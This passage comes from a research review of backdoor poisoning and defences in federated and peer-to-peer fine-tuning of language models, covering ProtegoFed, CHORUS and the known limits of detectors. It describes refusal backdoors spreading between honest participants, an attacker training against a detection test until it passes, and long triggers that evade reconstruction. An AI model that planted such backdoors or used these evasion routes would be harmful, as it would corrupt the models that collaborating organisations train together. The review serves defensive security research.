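With no malicious client to exclude, detection has to move to the individual examples. In Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, the clients do most of this work once, before training begins:

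1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using one $B$ matrix in the model's last layer.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses the gradient as a mixture of frequencies, compresses the result to two dimensions and clusters the examples.
3. It sends the server the centre of its largest cluster, calculated before the compression.
4. The server clusters these centres and returns the average of the main group.
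5. The client adds this average to its own data as a reference point, clusters again and keeps only the examples that fall in the same cluster as the reference.

The method relies on poisoned examples having similar gradients, because they all train the model to give the same answer to many different questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the separation of poisoned from clean examples to the frequency transform. But the transform as published preserves every distance and angle between gradients, and the method keeps all the frequencies, so clustering the original gradients should work about as well.

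Detection depended heavily on which matrix was monitored. On one dataset, monitoring the last layer's $B$ caught every poisoned example with no false alarms. Monitoring the last layer's $A$ caught 37%, and the reported scores imply that only about 8% of its flags were correct, which is no better than chance when 10% of the examples are poisoned. The zero gradient at the start explains the poor result for $A$. The first layer's $B$ was also close to chance, although Safe-FedLLM's probe relies on that layer. The probe has the advantages of labelled training data and updates accumulated over several steps on harmful text.

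In the main test, 10% of each of the 25 clients' data was poisoned. Across four question-answering datasets and four attacks, ProtegoFed found 92–100% of poisoned examples and reduced the ASR to zero in all 16 cases. FreqFed left the ASR above 90% in 13 of them. ProtegoFed also reduced the ASR to zero on nine models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. On the smallest model, nearly half of the examples it removed were clean, but accuracy didn't fall. On entirely clean data, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

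The exchange with the server is important when some clients hold mostly poisoned data, because their largest cluster is the poisoned one. Zhao and colleagues tested a case in which 60% of the clients held data that was 70% poisoned, from two different attacks. Recall was 11% without the server's reference point and 99% with it. The method fails if most of the data at every client is poisoned.

ProtegoFed depends on clients that want to clean their data, so it can't stop a malicious client. When 40% of clients were malicious, the ASR was 40.3% with ProtegoFed alone and zero when the server also ran FreqFed. ProtegoFed doesn't require the server to see any client's update, so the training itself could use secure aggregation, although the server still needs each client's cluster centre.

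### Fine-tuning without a server

When participants exchange adapters directly, honest participants can pass on a backdoor. Biswas and colleagues connected 16 participants, one of them malicious, in a network where each had three neighbours. For about ten rounds, the malicious participant's neighbours refused triggered requests no more often than usual. The ASR then rose to an average of 48–63% across two models and two datasets.

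The CHORUS defence tests how a received adapter behaves. The recipient shows the model an example in which a request containing an unusual word is refused, then makes another request containing the same word. The word need not be the attacker's trigger. A model with a refusal backdoor is much more likely than a clean model to copy the refusal. If the model refuses more than 25% of the prompts, the recipient votes to reject the adapter. The sender's neighbours decide by majority vote.

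This signal also fades. The attacker's average refusal rate on the test fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, probably because a model that has memorised its target is less affected by examples. The second test uses exactly this property. The recipient collects phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measures how much more likely each phrase $y$ becomes when an example in the prompt contains it:

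$$\Delta(\theta,y)=\mathbb E\big[\ell_\theta(y\mid\text{with example})-\ell_\theta(y\mid\text{without})\big],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token under adapter $\theta$. In one case, showing the attacker's refusal phrase raised this value by 1.07 for the recipient's own adapter and changed it by −0.08 for the attacker's. CHORUS rejects an adapter if its change is less than a tenth of the recipient's.

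On Llama 2 with one dataset, each test alone caught 90–92% of malicious adapters. Together, the tests caught all of them across both models and both datasets, with false positive rates of 0.1–4.7% and an average attack success rate of at most 2.2%. An attacker that trained against the first test eventually passed it, but the second still rejected its adapter. Biswas and colleagues did not test an attacker that trained against the second. CHORUS made training three to four times slower. Both tests are built for refusals, so the results don't extend to backdoors that insert links or insults.

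### Comparison with the image experiments

| Study | Model size (weights) | Clients | Source of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 7–8 billion | 10, three per round | 20–50% of clients |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 10, all in every round | 1–4 clients |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1–70 billion | 25 | Poisoned data at honest clients |
| Biswas and colleagues | 7–8 billion | 16, three neighbours each | 1–3 participants |

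The language models are hundreds of times larger than the image classifiers, but the groups of clients are smaller than BackFed's 100 for CIFAR-10 or 3,550 for handwriting. These groups resemble consortia of organisations more than populations of phones. A server would receive updates from each client often enough to keep a useful record, but wrongly excluding one of ten clients could lose a tenth of the data.

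Attackers seem to gain less from enlarging their updates when fine-tuning language models. In Chen and colleagues' work, attackers multiplied their updates by only 1.2, and a factor of 2 made the model produce repetitive nonsense. There is therefore less enlargement for limits on update length to restrict than there was in the first attacks on image models.

Two detectors showed the same weaknesses on language models as on images. As on CIFAR-10, FLAME rejected a larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones. AlignIns, which Biswas and colleagues adapted to compare neighbours, rejected 34–37% of honest adapters, largely because of its strict cutoff. Its results again varied between runs. With Llama 2 on one dataset, two of three runs ended with little or no backdoor, while in the third at least one honest participant's ASR reached 100%.

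Methods that reconstruct a trigger from pixel gradients don't transfer directly to language models, because a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. Biswas and colleagues tried a method for text that searches a model's ordinary output for leaked triggers. They trained a backdoored adapter that had a long trigger and an attack success rate of 100%, and the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of generated text.
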